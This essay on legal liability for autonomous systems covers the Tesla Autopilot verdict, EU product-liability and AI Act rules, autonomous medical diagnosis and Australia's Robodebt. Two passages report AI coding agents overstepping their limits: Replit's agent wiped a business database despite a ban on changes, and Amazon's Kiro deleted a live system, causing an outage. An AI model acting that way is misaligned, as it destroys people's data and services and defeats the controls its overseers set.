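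Waymo's American crash record is the best evidence so far, and the consultation cites part of it. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that results from American cities will carry over to London's more complex roads.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, juries decide many questions of liability after the harm has occurred. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

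McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Tesla replied that the car was not defective and that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Carscoops quotes the company's argument that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

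In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s Autopilot fatality case* describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash. The table shows how the jury arrived at about $243 million in damages.

| | Full loss | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
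| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | $242.6 million |

In Florida, a defendant normally pays only for its own share of the fault. McGee was responsible for the other 67% of the loss, about $86 million, and few drivers could pay anything close to that. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside because the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that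 are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but only 1.6 times the full amount, so whether it exceeds the cap could depend on which figure the court uses.

A trial like this gives companies a reason to keep records, but also a reason to avoid creating some of them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, which an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. A jury may think the worst of a company that can't produce its records. But a report showing that engineers knew of a weakness can help to justify punitive damages, so a company's lawyers may not want anyone to write one.

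The deterrent is also inconsistent, because it depends on whether a case settles. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If it had settled, Tesla would have paid about a quarter as much, and the public might have learned very little.

### Software as a product in the European Union

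The European Union is making it easier for injured people to win claims against manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own laws.

If a delivery robot new in 2027 injured bus passengers in a crash like the one in Tallinn, the directive would require the passengers to prove that a defect caused their injuries, but not that anyone was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act has the same rule. The directive now treats software as a product in its own right, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, so the passengers might also sue a separate firm that supplied the program for reading traffic lights. Free, open-source software developed outside any business is excluded.

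Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence made more sense for products that stay the same after sale, such as kettles, than for robots that download new software every month.

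The passengers might need the company's own data to prove a defect. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the data, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is still too complex for the passengers to prove their case, they may need to show only that a defect was likely.

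The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs good test records to do so. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company gains nothing by not looking for defects. These rules give companies a better reason to produce evidence than the American system does, although a bad test result can still hurt them.

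The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, the harms software agents are most likely to cause. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Replit's coding agent wiped a database of business records in 2025 despite its user's temporary ban on changes. A firm that lost its records this way would have to rely on its contract or prove negligence.

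In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume that a proven fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

### The human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act regulates AI but doesn't provide compensation for harm. Developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

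These rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and welfare decisions, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay also affects compensation, because an injured person cannot rely on a presumption based on a broken safety rule until that rule applies.

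Medsker and Virmani warn that a required human check often works as a "liability shield", since a company can blame whoever approved the action. They give the example of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, Kiro was assigned to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, because somebody could have limited Kiro's permissions beforehand, even though nobody could have stepped in once it started. Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes did not cover the agent, and whether it should was a decision for the company rather than for one engineer.

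A company is less likely to escape liability by blaming the software itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer C$812.

### When no doctor reads the image

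Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medical regulator, authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could diagnose a disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

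Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, led its pivotal trial, published in 2018. He and his colleagues recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 primary care sites. After brief training, clinic staff took the photographs that the software assessed. An independent reading centre assessed each case from more detailed photographs and scans, and the researchers compared its findings with the software's for the 819 people with complete results.

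The software detected 87.2% of the people who had more than mild disease (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not (88.3% to 92.7%). At these rates, if a clinic tested 1,000 people and 100 had more than mild disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and needlessly refer about 84 of the other 900.

The American Medical Association says that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis. Digital Diagnostics, which makes one such system, accepts this liability when clinics use the system as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. A doctor could still be liable for using it on an unsuitable patient or ignoring a referral. Accepting liability gives the company and its insurer good reason to monitor errors, but the company does so under its own commitment rather than a general law.

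It also does not guarantee that the 13 patients would receive anything. The FDA authorised the system knowing that it would miss about one case in eight, so a miss does not by itself show a defect or negligence. A patient would have a better claim if, for example, the software performed much worse with a new camera and the company had not checked.

By 2026, some medical AI systems were starting to act as well as diagnose. In January, Utah announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company has taken out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. By the 3/n rule, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. A rate just under that limit could be too high for a drug with dangerous interactions.

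*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses networks of agents that might order tests or adjust doses. In such a network, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. If three agents in a chain were each right 95% of the time, and every error carried through, the chain would be right only about 86% of the time. Liability also becomes harder to assign, because the agents may come from different companies. IDx-DR's developer could accept liability because its product does one task under fixed conditions. A company that accepted liability for an agent that depends on several others' outputs would take on risks it cannot test alone.

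### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a test case for whether machine autonomy is what makes responsibility hard to assign. From 2015 to 2019 the government used a simple calculation to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The government divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The calculation spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. She therefore appeared to have hidden income, and the government could demand money back unless she produced payslips that might be several years old.

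According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In July 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had saved about A$406 million but cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

The calculation was predictable, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way did not fit the law, but responsibility was still divided. One department was in charge of the law, another ran the scheme, and ministers approved a proposal that left out the legal problem. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding. Officials also misled the ombudsman who investigated in 2017. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that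 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times in total.

Responsibility can therefore become hard to trace even when a system does not learn and has no claim to agency. But several people did foresee the harm Robodebt caused, and the Commission could identify them because they had left emails and legal advice behind. This differs from the gap Matthias described, in which nobody could have foreseen the harm. A learning system might cause harm that nobody foresaw, but an organisation could also make foreseen harm look unforeseen by hiding its legal advice.

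Laws that apply only to AI would miss schemes like Robodebt. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging. A duty to show that an automated decision is lawful and accurate before it is used would protect people better if it applied to any automated decision, however simple the software.

### Compensation, deterrence and explanation

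The table compares what each system offers an injured person and how much it encourages care.

| System | Compensation | Deterrence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British self-driving law, once fully in force | From an insurer, without proof of fault | Penalties, loss of authorisation, and prison for hiding safety information | Inspectors can investigate, but much of the company's data is confidential |
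| American jury trial | Potentially very large, but slow and uncertain | Strong but irregular | Detailed if there is a trial, often little if there is a settlement |
| EU product liability | From the manufacturer, if the product was defective | Steady, because good records help to rebut presumptions | The claimant can obtain evidence relevant to the claim |
| Developer's insurance for autonomous diagnosis | Only if the patient can prove a valid claim | Depends on the insurer and the medical regulator | Depends on the claim |
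| Australian government, after Robodebt | Refunds and damages after lawsuits | Weak while the scheme ran | Very full, but years late |

Britain's approach is the best of these for someone who needs money quickly. More than seven years after the Key Largo crash, the American courts still have not decided what Tesla owes. But in Britain, a cyclist whose insurance claim succeeds at once may never find out why the car hit her, and the insurer and manufacturer can settle in private. Britain could give injured people a right to see the inspectors' main findings about their own accident without having to sue.

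An explanation can also lead to more compensation. In 2021 Robodebt's victims settled for A$112 million on top of their refunds. They returned to court after the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.
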